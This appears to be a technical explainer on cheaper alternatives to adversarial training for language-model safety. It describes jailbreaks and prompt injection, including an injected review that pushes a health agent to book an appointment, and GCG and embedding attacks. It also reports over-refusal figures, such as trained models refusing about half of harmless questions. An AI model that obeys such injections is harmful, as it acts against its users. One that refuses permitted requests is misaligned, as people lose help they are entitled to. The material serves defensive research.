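# Low-cost alternatives to dedicated adversarial training for language model safety

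## Attacks, budgets and the terms used to compare defences

Adversarial training hardens a machine-learning model by computing attacks against its current state during training and teaching it to resist them. For a large language model, which produces text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, this takes a lot of computation, because finding each attack can require running the model many times. The largest AI laboratories can pay for that search and for staff who attack their models by hand, but a small company or university group that adapts an open model, or builds a product on a rented one, usually cannot. The cheaper methods reduce the search for attacks, train on attacks prepared in advance, or leave the model unchanged and put checks around it.

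The attacks considered here reach a model through its input while it is in use. The attacker needs no access to the model's training or to its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), a survey based on 932 security papers, calls these inference-time attacks. The two kinds that matter most here differ in who the attacker is.

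### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. For example, a model might refuse a request that a user types plainly, but answer it when the user rewrites it as a line of dialogue in a play. The user is the attacker and controls the whole message, but cannot edit the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company running the service places before the conversation.

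*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) defines the attacker's problem as finding a prompt P such that JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True. G is the harmful goal, LLM(P) is the model's response, and JUDGE is the method used to decide whether the response fulfils the goal. P may be any sequence of tokens of any length, so no defender can list all the candidates.

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction hidden in outside content (a web page, an email, a tool result) that diverts a model from its user's task. The threat is greatest for agents, which are models that can call tools such as a calendar or a payment service. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a health application. A user asks whether a certain dentist has good reviews, and the agent calls a tool that returns them. The attacker wrote one of the reviews and used its content field to tell the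 agent to book an appointment. If the agent books it, the attack has succeeded, and the victim is the user, who did nothing wrong. If the agent only reports the reviews, the attack has failed.

*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes what most work on prompt injection assumes an attacker can control. The attacker can insert text into the output of one or more tools, but cannot change the system prompt, the user's request, the model's weights or its decoding process. This access is enough because, as *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out, language models work directly on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data. A defender cannot simply tell the agent to ignore every instruction in a tool result, because some are legitimate. A booking site may need the code it sent to the user's inbox, for example, and an agent that ignores the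 request for it will not finish the booking.

Iyer and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of attack by how they succeed. A jailbreak succeeds when the model produces harmful output, and this kind of injection succeeds when the model takes an unwanted action. A short program can check the trace an action leaves, but a person or an automated judge has to read and assess an output.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who respond

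A static attack is fixed in advance, while an adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. Debenedetti and colleagues found that repeating the user's request after every tool result was a reasonable defence for an agent against their own fixed injection, but thought it unlikely to hold against an attacker who knows about the repetition and words the injection accordingly. They also warn that it is extremely easy to build a weak defence that still stops any one specific attack. Chao and colleagues note that when prompts that broke an undefended model are replayed against a defended one, their success rate is only a lower bound on how often a determined attacker would succeed.

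The static attacks that need the fewest resources are scripted attack variants, which use a fixed template, paraphrase rule or format change to rewrite harmful requests without adapting them to the model under test. Automated red teaming, in which a program or another model searches for inputs that make the target fail, is among the more resource-intensive attacks.

A continuous attack makes a small numerical change to the model's internal representation of a prompt, rather than changing its words. The result generally corresponds to no text that anyone could type, so an attacker who can only type prompts can't use it. Trainers like it because they can calculate directly from the model which way to change the numbers, whereas finding an effective change of words takes trial and error.

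A held-out attack is a type used only for testing, not for training. If a team trains on paraphrases and role-play and then tests on translations, the translations are held out, and the result gives some evidence of how the defence would handle attacks the team never thought of. Coverage is the share of a defined set of attack types, targets or risks that a test or training set includes. For instance, Iyer and colleagues sort attacks into a grid of 24 cells, and three leading benchmarks together cover at most six of them, or 25%.

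### Scoring a defence

The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests, on which the attack achieves its aim. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write it for N test cases as

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y),

where f(xᵢ) is the model's response to test case xᵢ, y is the behaviour the attacker wants, and c equals 1 if the response exhibits that behaviour and 0 if it does not. The choice between attempts and requests as the denominator can change the figure completely. Take 40 harmful requests with ten attempts on each, and let exactly one attempt per request succeed. The ASR is 10% of attempts and 100% of requests.

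At-least-one ASR is the share of harmful requests on which at least one attack from a set succeeds. It is useful because it includes requests on which the most successful single attack fails but another works. *MIXAT* (2025), a paper on adversarial training that needs little compute, reports a test of Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, after fine-tuning on paraphrased harmful requests. The most successful single attack type worked on 23 of the 40 test requests (57.5%). At-least-one ASR was 77.5%, or 31 requests, so other attacks worked on eight requests where the most successful one had failed. Adding an attack to the set can raise at-least-one ASR but cannot lower it, so two such rates are comparable only if they use the same set of attacks.

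A judge model labels responses as safe or unsafe in an evaluation, so its mistakes directly affect the ASR. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 300 prompts and responses. A simple rule that searches for set phrases matched the experts' vote 56.0% of the time. The best judge, Llama-3-70B with a custom prompt, matched it 90.7% of the time but labelled 11.6% of the acceptable responses as harmful. At that rate, a model that gave only acceptable responses would have a measured ASR of about 12%.

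Tests of agents can often avoid the problem. In AgentDojo, a fixed function inspects the simulated environment afterwards and checks whether, say, the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues also chose this method because an injection strong enough to hijack the agent might hijack a judge model too.

A low ASR means little by itself, since a model that does nothing also has an ASR of zero. Researchers therefore also measure utility, which is performance on legitimate tasks. For agents, they report it both without an attack (benign utility) and during one (utility under attack). Dhouib and colleagues tested a filter, PromptGuard 2, in front of an agent built on Google's open model Gemma. With the filter, ASR fell from 39.5% to 16.1%, but utility under attack also fell, from 64.0% to 42.9%.

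Over-refusal is declining harmless requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) found that Meta's Llama 2, running with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of 250 safe questions, including one about where to buy a can of coke. The paper proposes that the model was too sensitive to particular words. Llama 2 is now an old model, but one would expect the same oversensitivity from any defence that learns the vocabulary of attacks instead of their purpose.

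### Four ways to adjust the weights

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples that pair a prompt with a target answer. Each step raises the probability of the target's tokens. If a model assigns a refusal a 5% probability after some jailbreak, a team can train it on that jailbreak with the refusal as the target until that probability is close to 100%. If the target answers come from another source, the model may also pick up that source's style.

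Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers so that the preferred one becomes more likely than the rejected one. In the dentist example, the preferred answer reports the reviews and the rejected one books the appointment. The objective compares each answer's probability with its probability under a frozen copy of the model, and rewards only the gap between the two results. If both answers start with a probability of 0.010, and the preferred one drops to 0.008 while the rejected one drops to 0.001, the ratio between them goes from 1:1 to 8:1. The DPO objective improves even though the model is now less likely to give the preferred answer.

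Self-distillation closes that loophole by training a model to reproduce the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself. In Dhouib and colleagues' version, the frozen copy receives clean reviews, while the model in training receives the same reviews, some with an injection added. The model learns to continue as if the injection were absent, but it also learns the frozen copy's errors.

LoRA is a way of storing and training the change to a model's weights, and a team can combine it with any of these objectives. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. *MIXAT* writes this as W = W₀ + (λA)B, where W₀ is an original weight matrix, A and B are thin matrices, and λ is a number that sets the strength of the change. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, meaning that A and B are 16 numbers wide on their narrow side, LoRA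 trains 131,072 numbers instead, less than 1% as many. A team can also alter λ after training, and setting it to 0 restores the original model.

### One cycle, four bills

Nearly all the methods follow the same cycle. A team writes, downloads or searches for attacks, runs them against the model and records the responses. It then changes the model, or the prompts, filters and permissions around it, and tests again, preferably including some attacks it did not use to make the change. Adversarial training repeats this cycle thousands of times in a single run, whereas a team that patches a filter may complete it once a month.

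The cost of the cycle has four parts, and methods that look equally cheap can be cheap in different ones.

**Attack generation** can take anywhere from almost none to most of the budget. *MIXAT* used paraphrases from a commercial model, which cost less than a dollar per run. Replacing a tenth of the training attacks with ones that a program optimised token by token raised the estimated cost of an otherwise similar run from about $11 to $80. Both runs made 300 weight updates, so practically all the extra money went on finding attacks.

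The cost of training usually refers to the cost of **weight updates**, which require hours on rented accelerators, the specialised chips (mostly GPUs) that run large models. This cost grows with the size of the model and the number of training steps, and it is zero for a defence that leaves the model unchanged.

**Evaluation** costs are easy to underestimate. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that a full pass through AgentDojo with GPT-4o cost about $35 for 629 attack cases, or some six cents each, and $4 for 97 ordinary tasks. Those figures are for a static test. An adaptive attacker, by contrast, tries many candidate injections on each case, and each try requires a full run of the agent. At the same rate, trying 100 candidates on each of 80 cases would cost roughly $445.

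Because evaluation is expensive, researchers test less. *SecPO* (2026), a method of adversarial training against injection, was tested with static attacks on every AgentDojo task but with adaptive attacks on only 80 pairings of a user task with an attacker's goal. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own injections, tested only two models on one of its two test environments, citing cost. *MIXAT* also attributes its small samples to the cost of evaluation. With 40 requests, a single changed verdict moves the ASR by 2.5 percentage points.

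**Staff time** hardly appears in published cost estimates, which tend to count hardware and API fees, but it can be the largest expense. To build InjecAgent, Zhan and colleagues went through 330 tools by hand to find the 17 whose output an outsider could plausibly alter. They then had to fix about 30% of the attack instructions GPT-4 had written, because details were missing. Röttger and colleagues had two people label every response to 450 prompts from five model configurations, which makes 4,500 labels. Mazeika and colleagues argue for automated red teaming because manual work scales poorly. For a small team, two days of an engineer's time will generally cost more than a training run priced in tens of dollars.

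### What access allows

A team's options depend first on whether it holds the weights. A team running an open-weight model on its own or rented machines can retrain it and compute continuous attacks, which require access to the model's internal numbers. A team that rents a model through an interface can only send and receive text, but it can filter inputs and outputs, write a better system prompt, or restrict what the model is able to do. If the provider sells fine-tuning, the team can also supply training examples, but it still can't access the internal numbers, and the provider decides which training objectives are available.

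Researchers' labels match this division only roughly. Mazeika and colleagues distinguish model-level defences, which alter the model, from system-level defences, which add measures on top of it. They count system prompts as model-level, although any renter can write one. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses four families: prompting, alignment (further training), filtering, and system-level defences (here, limits on the actions open to an agent). Only alignment needs the weights, and a team with the weights can use all four families together.

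Renters may also have to pay to repeat their evaluations, because a provider can change the model behind the interface and earlier test results may become outdated without notice. Chao and colleagues name evolving commercial interfaces among the reasons why published jailbreak results are hard to reproduce.

A small team here means one that rents one to eight accelerators and spends tens to hundreds of dollars on a training run. This budget range is realistic, since the published *MIXAT* estimates run from about $7 to $243 for models with 7 to 32 billion weights. It excludes work on the largest models and covers only one run, though a project normally needs several to get the settings right.

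### The benchmarks

Six public test sets supply most of the evidence on these methods.

| Benchmark | Source | What it contains | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Mazeika and colleagues | Harmful requests for comparing attacks and defences | 510 behaviours, 400 of them text only |
| JailbreakBench | Chao and colleagues | Harmful requests, each with a harmless counterpart on the same topic | 100 harmful, 100 harmless |
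| XSTest | Röttger and colleagues | Safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, for measuring over-refusal | 250 safe, 200 unsafe for contrast |
| InjecAgent | Zhan and colleagues | Agents that have just received a tool result with an injection in it | 1,054 cases |
| AgentDojo | Debenedetti and colleagues | Agents working through office, messaging, travel and banking tasks under injection | 97 tasks, 629 attack cases at release |
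| AgentDyn | Li and colleagues | Longer, open-ended agent tasks in which some outside instructions are legitimate | 60 tasks, 560 attack cases |

The totals for the agent benchmarks count combinations of user tasks and attacker goals. Zhan and colleagues combined 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to get 1,054 cases, and AgentDojo's 629 cases come from 27 attacker goals. AgentDojo has grown since its release, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations. Li and colleagues built AgentDyn after finding that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to revise its plan based on what it reads. On the other 91, a defence can score well by making the agent keep to its first plan and ignore every instruction it encounters.

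## Adversarial training: how it works and what a run costs

Adversarial training comes from image recognition, where researchers alter pictures slightly to fool a classifier and then train the classifier on the altered pictures. The version for language models keeps the same two-part objective:

min over θ of E[ max over x̂ ∈ S(x) of L(f(x̂; θ), y) ].

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for a prompt, y for the answer the trainer wants, and S(x) for the set of altered prompts that the attacker may use. L is the loss, a number that is high when the model's output is bad, and E averages over the training data. The inner "max" is a search for the most damaging alteration of each prompt, given the current weights. The outer "min" changes the weights so that even this alteration does little damage. Each change to the weights can make the previous attacks obsolete, so the inner search has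 to run repeatedly.

The methods in this section differ mainly in their choice of S(x), which largely determines how much a run costs and which attacks the trained model can resist.

### One training step

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if it produces any wrong label. But a language model can produce endlessly many outputs, so trainers usually aim the attack at one particular harmful answer. Each training example has a harmful request x, an unsafe answer u that an attacker wants, and a refusal r.

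The step begins with the inner search. The trainer freezes the weights and looks for the altered prompt x̂ that makes the unsafe answer u as probable as possible. The trainer then keeps x̂ fixed and updates the weights to lower a combined loss, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2024:

Loss = log P(u | x̂) − log P(r | x̂) − log P(a | q).

The first term is the "away" loss, which falls as the unsafe answer becomes less probable under attack. The second is the "toward" loss, which falls as the refusal becomes more probable. The third is the utility loss, which uses an ordinary question q with a good answer a and no attack.

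Suppose that an attack has raised the probability of the unsafe answer to 60%, while the refusal stands at 5%. The away loss is log 0.60 = −0.51 and the toward loss is −log 0.05 = 3.00. If training brings the unsafe answer down to 6% and the refusal up to 50%, the two losses become −2.81 and 0.69, and their sum falls from 2.49 to −2.12. (Real answers have many tokens and far smaller probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same.)

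The away loss has no lower limit, so a model could keep improving its score by further reducing a probability that is already negligible. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds cut-offs to the toward and away losses, beyond which the slope drops to a thousandth of its normal value. A model that refuses everything does very well on both of these losses, and Mazeika and colleagues found that they needed the utility loss to prevent this.

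### R2D2 and the cost of searching over words

Mazeika and colleagues used these losses in R2D2, which Xhonneux and colleagues describe as the first adversarial training algorithm to make a language model more robust against various attacks. In R2D2, S(x) contains every prompt formed by adding a short string of tokens to the end of the original request. A program called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) searches for the string to add.

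With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a string of only ten tokens has about 10⁴⁵ possible forms. A program can't test them all or move gradually from one word to another, so it has to propose replacements and run the model to see which help. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, one R2D2 attack takes 2,565 forward passes, in which the model processes a text, and 5 backward passes, which calculate how changing each number would affect the result. R2D2 saves some of this work by refreshing its attacks only every few training steps, but a run on a model with seven billion weights still took 16 hours on eight A100 accelerators.

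In *MIXAT*'s tests, GCG never succeeded against the R2D2 version of Zephyr-7B, but paraphrased requests succeeded 65% of the time. Xhonneux and colleagues also noticed that the model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and that polite wording got it to answer harmful requests too. The model had partly learned to refuse commands, because most of the training requests were commands.

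### Continuous attacks on embeddings

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Continuous adversarial training (CAT), the method that Xhonneux and colleagues proposed, attacks those numbers directly. Its S(x) contains every version of the prompt whose embeddings lie within a small distance ε of the originals. The search starts from the original prompt and repeats one calculation ten times:

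δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ log P(u | x + δ)).

δ is the change to the embeddings so far. The gradient ∇ gives, for every number in the embeddings, the direction that makes the unsafe answer more probable. The sign function keeps only the direction, and α sets the size of the step. If δ grows beyond the permitted distance, the program pulls it back to the boundary. For most models the permitted distance was between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding.

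Each repetition takes one forward and one backward pass, so a complete attack takes 20 passes, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues also used LoRA and 4-bit quantization, which stores the model's weights at low precision to save memory.

They estimate that R2D2's full training takes 299 times as much computation as their own method. That ratio matches their totals for CAPO, a variant of CAT: 165,632,000 passes for R2D2 against 552,960. Their total for CAT itself is 234,000, which gives a ratio of about 708. Neither ratio is a good guide to the difference in price. At the prices in *MIXAT*, R2D2 costs about ten times as much as CAT. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, estimate that R2D2 uses roughly 4 to 20 times as many operations per training step. These studies ran different versions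 of R2D2 and measured different things, but a reasonable budgeting estimate is that CAT costs about a tenth as much as R2D2.

CAPO (continuous adversarial preference optimization) uses the same attack but replaces the three losses with one that resembles DPO. It compares the model under attack with a frozen copy that sees the clean prompt:

g = log[P(r | x̂) / P₀(r | x)] − log[P(u | x̂) / P₀(u | x)], with loss (g − 1/(2β))².

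P₀ is the frozen copy's probability, and g measures how far training has shifted the balance from the unsafe answer to the refusal. DPO's loss keeps falling as g grows, whereas this loss is lowest at a target value of g. With β = 0.25 the target is 2, so the loss is the same at g = 3 as at g = 1. Staying close to the frozen copy also discourages blanket refusal, so CAPO needs no ordinary conversations in its training data.

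CAPO's results vary widely between models. Xhonneux and colleagues found that none of their main attacks worked on Phi-3-Mini after CAPO training. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) retrained Mistral-7B with CAPO for *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, and attacks still succeeded 44% of the time on average.

### Why changed numbers help against changed words

Xhonneux and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that training a model to resist continuous attacks also helps it resist text attacks, even though nobody can type a continuous attack. When they ran CAPO on Google's small open model Gemma with the attack switched off, the model became no more robust, so the gain came from the attack rather than the extra fine-tuning. On a small set of Gemma models, the loss under continuous attack also correlated almost perfectly with the loss under GCG (r = 0.99).

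In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) analyse a simplified transformer without the usual non-linear parts. They derive an upper limit on its error under attacks on the original input, and this limit falls as the radius of the embedding attacks used in training grows. The result helps explain why training against embedding attacks also protects against attacks on the original input, although a linear transformer is much simpler than a chat model.

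In practice, the transfer is much weaker for some attacks than for others. Zhang and colleagues tested the released CAT version of Zephyr-7B with plain requests, jailbreaks written by people, GCG and one other automated attack, and measured an average ASR of 5%. *MIXAT* tested the same released model and added three attacks that reword the request, two of which use another model to keep revising it. Each of the three succeeded on at least 40% of requests, and at-least-one ASR was 70%. Training on small shifts around a plainly worded request protects fairly well against that request and against odd strings attached to it, but a thorough rewording apparently moves the request further than those shifts cover.

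### Attacks on hidden layers

Latent adversarial training makes the change deeper inside the model. A model processes text through a stack of layers, each passing a hidden state (a list of numbers for every token) to the next. The attack alters the hidden state at a chosen layer, and the layers above must still produce a safe answer. The hope is that one change at this depth can imitate many wordings of an attack.

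In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier latent methods imitate too few kinds of jailbreak. Some push the model towards one fixed harmful answer. Others remove a single direction associated with refusal from the hidden states, which mostly makes the model comply directly. Real jailbreaks also produce harmful answers as role-play, as code or in other languages.

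Their alternative searches for directions to add to the hidden state without using a target answer. It adds many different directions at an early layer and measures how each one moves the hidden state at a later layer, averaged over a batch of harmful requests. These average movements form the columns of a matrix C, and the search adjusts the directions to maximise C's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. The norm is large when the columns are long and point in different directions. Two columns of length 1 give a norm of 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are perpendicular. The search therefore favours directions whose effects are strong, similar across many requests, and different from one another. The model then learns to refuse harmful requests when any of these directions is added, while a second loss keeps its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

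Chen and colleagues compared this with four other latent methods on three models with seven or eight billion weights, mostly on a single GPU. The clearest gain was against harmful requests disguised as programming tasks. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average harmfulness score for that attack was 23.3 without a defence, between 18.9 and 20.2 with the other methods, and 6.3 with the new one. In a further experiment that supports their explanation, training on the 64 most dissimilar of the 512 directions found by the search worked as well as training on all of them.

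Over-refusal still rose. Before training, Llama-3-8B refused about 10% of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts in a test called OR-Bench. Latent training towards a fixed answer raised this to 38%, and the target-free method raised it to 20%. This comparison may overstate the target-free method's advantage, since its training data included 1,000 other OR-Bench prompts. On Mistral-7B, three older methods led to slightly fewer refusals than the target-free method. Two of them removed a refusal direction, and the third generated its own adversarial prompts.

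### MixAT: starting from a paraphrase

MixAT (2025) combines a change of words with a change of numbers. It first rewords a harmful request, using one of 40 persuasion strategies, and then runs CAT's search around the embeddings of the new wording. If R(x) is the set of paraphrases, S(x) becomes

{ x′ + δ : x′ ∈ R(x), ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }.

The paraphrase changes the request more than a small ε allows, and the continuous search then makes fine adjustments with little compute. By default, half the training batches start from paraphrases and half from the plain request. Without the plain requests, the model can become worse at refusing undisguised harmful requests.

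How the two operations are combined matters. *MIXAT* also describes DualAT, which trains on paraphrases in some batches and on continuous attacks around plain requests in others, but never applies both to the same request. On Zephyr-7B, at-least-one ASR was 22.5% for DualAT and 15% for MixAT at the default mix. At the other proportions tested, it ranged from 15% to 72.5% for DualAT and from 5% to 22.5% for MixAT. With the same short training schedule, at-least-one ASR was 75% without paraphrases and 22.5% with paraphrases in a tenth of batches.

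GCG remained the main weakness of the MixAT model, with a success rate of 12.5%. Adding some GCG attacks to the training reduced this to 2.5%, and reduced the share of prompts on which at least one attack succeeded to 7.5%, but the training cost more than seven times as much. It also helped to compute the attacks afresh during training, since a version of MixAT that used attacks prepared in advance against the original model was clearly less robust.

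### Where the computation goes

He and colleagues give a simple way to estimate the work in one training step. Let N be the number of weights and T the number of tokens. A forward pass takes about 2NT operations. A backward pass that calculates only how to change the input takes another 2NT, so one round of CAT's attack costs 4NT, and k rounds cost 4kNT. The update needs a forward pass for a clean example and one for an attacked example, plus the backward work to reach the LoRA matrices, for a total of about 8NT. The whole step therefore costs about

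(4k + 8)NT.

With ten attack rounds, the total is 48NT operations, and finding the attack takes 40NT (83%) of them. For a model with seven billion weights (N) and an example of 512 tokens (T), that is about 172 trillion operations.

In this formula, LoRA reduces the computation needed for the update, but not the 40 units used by the attack. Using one attack round instead of ten would reduce the step from 48 units to 12. Xhonneux and colleagues tried this with CAPO, making the single attack step as large as the permitted distance, and got similar robustness with a slightly greater loss of utility. This is probably the easiest saving for a small team to try, since it only means changing two settings.

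He and colleagues reduce the computation needed for both halves of latent training. For the update, they freeze the model and train a small correction to the hidden states at one layer. The correction changes only a few directions in each hidden state, so it has on average 0.0118% as many trainable parameters as the model has weights. On their smallest model, GCG succeeded 61% of the time when the correction covered only the last token, compared with 26% when it covered the last 20. The correction also worked poorly near the top of the model, where the disturbance had already passed through most of the layers.

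The attack search runs on a pruned surrogate, a copy of the model with some of its internal units removed, and the resulting attack is then applied to the full model. Each unit's score is its activity multiplied by its influence on the loss. Removing the lowest-scoring quarter of units cut the work per step by about 20% and raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 26% to 33%. Removing a random quarter gave an ASR of 95%, because attacks found on the damaged copy were no longer useful for training the full model. Removing the lowest-scoring half gave an ASR of 89%.

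Together, the two changes cut the operations per step by an average of 29.6% compared with latent training that updates every weight. The reduction was 41% on a model with three billion weights but only 16% on Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model tested. Robustness also fell moderately. GCG attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 2% after full latent training and 8% after CAT.

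The saving in memory may matter more to a small team. On the three-billion-weight model, peak memory use fell from 56 to 15 gigabytes, which would allow training on a much cheaper card. However, He and colleagues tested only classifiers, on tasks such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. A classifier has only a few possible outputs and can't refuse a harmless question, so the results are weak evidence of how well a chat model would perform after the same training.

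### What a run costs and what it buys

*MIXAT* has the most useful cost comparison because it estimates the cost of several methods on the same models and then attacks the trained models in the same way. The table lists those estimates with each model's at-least-one ASR and the share of XSTest's safe questions it answered.

| Model | Method | Hardware and time | Weight updates | Cost | At-least-one ASR | XSTest compliance |
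|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | No defence | – | – | – | 100% | 98.8% |
| Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | 8 A100, 16 h | 2,000 | $192.0 | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 2 A100, 6 h 40 min | 760 | $20.0 | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Zephyr-7B | Latent training, two versions | 1 H200, 1 h 40 min | 100 | $8.3 | 97.5% / 52.5% | 93.2% / 38.4% |
| Zephyr-7B | MixAT | 2 A100, 4 h | 300 | $11.2 | 15.0% | 74.0% |
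| Llama-3-8B | No defence | – | – | – | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 3 A100, 7 h 10 min | 760 | $32.3 | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | MixAT | 3 A100, 4 h 50 min | 300 | $21.9 | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | No defence | – | – | – | 100% | 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | CAT | 2 H200, 11 h 20 min | 760 | $113.3 | 82.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | MixAT | 2 H200, 5 h 15 min | 300 | $52.7 | 7.5% | 47.2% |

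The table uses the 15% for MixAT on Zephyr-7B from the main results of *MIXAT*, though the paper's text gives 12.5%. The R2D2 and CAT scores on Zephyr-7B are for the models their developers released. When the MixAT team retrained CAT on Zephyr-7B, it scored 67.5%. The dollar figures work out to about $1.50 an hour for an A100 and $5 for an H200, so a team with different prices can convert them.

MixAT costs less than CAT because it uses fewer updates. On the same two A100s, an update took 48 seconds with MixAT and about 32 seconds with CAT, but CAT used two and a half times as many updates. Latent training is also cheap because it used only 100 updates, although each cost more than twice as much as a MixAT update on the same H200.

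Despite its low cost, latent training worked poorly on Zephyr-7B. One version left the model almost as helpful as before but almost as easy to attack. The other cut at-least-one ASR to 52.5%, but the model's score on an easy multiple-choice science test fell from 81% to 32%, not far above guessing. MixAT reports that latent training was hard to tune. On Llama-3-8B, retraining with the developers' own code failed to reproduce the robustness of their released model, giving an at-least-one ASR of 67.5% instead of 40%.

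The scores depend partly on luck, since most of these attacks involve random choices and the test has only 40 requests. Three fresh rounds of attacks on the released CAT model gave at-least-one ASRs of 70%, 40% and 55%, while three on the MixAT model gave 12.5%, 17.5% and 15%. The 70% in the table is the worst of CAT's three results, but even CAT's best (40%) is more than twice MixAT's worst (17.5%).

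### The price in usefulness

MixAT made Qwen2.5-32B much harder to attack, but the share of XSTest's 250 harmless questions that the model answered fell from 98.8% to 47.2%. Few businesses would deploy such a model for general use.

The change barely showed on standard benchmarks. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, the same model's score fell from 81.1% to 80.7%. Xhonneux and colleagues explain that such scores can mislead because researchers usually run multiple-choice tests without the chat template, the fixed set of markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends in normal use. Without the template, the model isn't in the mode in which it has learned to refuse. Some of these tests also only compare the probabilities of the listed answers, so the model can't write a refusal. A team that checks its new model only on MMLU could therefore miss that it refuses half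 of its customers' more unusual questions.

The same problem affects WARDEN, an addition to these methods by Zhang and colleagues. Ordinary training averages the loss over all attacks in a batch, whereas WARDEN gives more weight to the attacks that the model handles worst. Each attack's weight is proportional to exp(loss/τ), and the program adjusts τ during training. For example, two attacks with losses of 1 and 3 receive 45% and 55% of the weight at τ = 10, but 12% and 88% at τ = 1. WARDEN adds little computation because it doesn't change the attacks themselves.

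On Mistral-7B, this cut CAPO's average ASR from 44% to 21% with little change in utility. On Zephyr-7B, the same version cut ASR from 23% to 12%, but the model answered only 47.5% of 40 very simple harmless requests, down from 97.5%. With one version of CAT with WARDEN, Llama-3-8B resisted every attack but answered only 65% of the harmless requests. Combining WARDEN with MixAT gave a better balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests on the two models where Zhang and colleagues tried it, although on Zephyr-7B the drop in average ASR from 1.25% to zero amounts to about two fewer successful attacks.

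### Adjusting the trade-off after training

A team that finds its model too cautious may be able to reduce λ, the strength of the LoRA change, instead of retraining. At λ = 1 the model keeps the full change from training, and at λ = 0.5 it keeps half.

*MIXAT* tested seven values of λ from 0 to 1.5 on Zephyr-7B. As λ rose, attacks succeeded less often and utility gradually declined. For the MixAT model, values between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of utility. Above 1, both the MixAT and CAT models began to lose a lot of utility through over-refusal. The MixAT model also became robust at lower values of λ than the CAT model did, so a team using MixAT has more room to lower λ.

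Changing λ takes no further training, so each new setting only needs testing. It would be sensible to measure over-refusal at several settings first, which takes a few hundred ordinary responses each, and then run the resource-intensive attacks only on the settings that are helpful enough to deploy. The range that worked for Zephyr-7B may not suit another model.

Retraining with a different random seed is another option. Three MixAT runs on Zephyr-7B that differed only in their seed all had an at-least-one ASR of 12.5%, but their compliance on XSTest was 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8%. At about $11 a run, a team could train three and keep the most helpful one, as long as it then confirms the choice on harmless questions not used in the selection.

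### From one run to a whole project

At these prices, adversarial training seems affordable for a small team that has a model's weights. Even R2D2, the expensive method that the others were designed to replace, cost $192 for a model with seven billion weights, which fits a budget of a few hundred dollars per run. MixAT gives a far better result for about a seventeenth of the price.

A whole project costs much more than a single run. The study that introduced CAT used at least 1,904 GPU hours across all its experiments, about 140 times as many as the one CAT run in the table. That would cost roughly $2,900 at $1.50 an hour, although some of the work ran on older hardware. Zhang and colleagues used at least 1,162 hours, even though they built on existing code and mostly changed how it combines the losses. Both studies covered several models, so a team protecting only one could spend less. It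 would still have to choose the attack distance, the number of updates and the balance between the losses.

Testing can easily cost more than training. According to *MIXAT*, running GCG against 240 harmful requests would take six days on one A100 for each model. At that rate, 40 requests would take about a day and cost $36, three times the price of the MixAT run that produced the model. A team that tried five settings with two seeds each would spend about $112 on training and $360 on GCG, not counting other attacks or paying anyone to read the results. It could spend less by eliminating the weaker candidates with cheaper attacks and running GCG only on the last one or two.

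Costs rise roughly in proportion to model size. A MixAT run on H200s cost $10.6 for a model with seven billion weights and $52.7 for one with 32 billion. If the pattern continued, a run for a model with 70 billion weights would cost around $115 and need about 430 gigabytes of accelerator memory, or four H200s. Xhonneux and colleagues lacked the computing power to try models of that size in 2024. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues still worked with models of seven or eight billion weights, and Zhang and colleagues left larger models to future work.

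The age of the models is a bigger source of uncertainty than their size. All the experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, none of which writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering. The training described here mostly teaches a model to begin with a short refusal, and a model that reasons first has many more chances to go wrong before it refuses. A team with a newer model can expect the cost estimate for a run to be about right, but will have to measure robustness itself.

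## Fine-tuning on scripted attack variants

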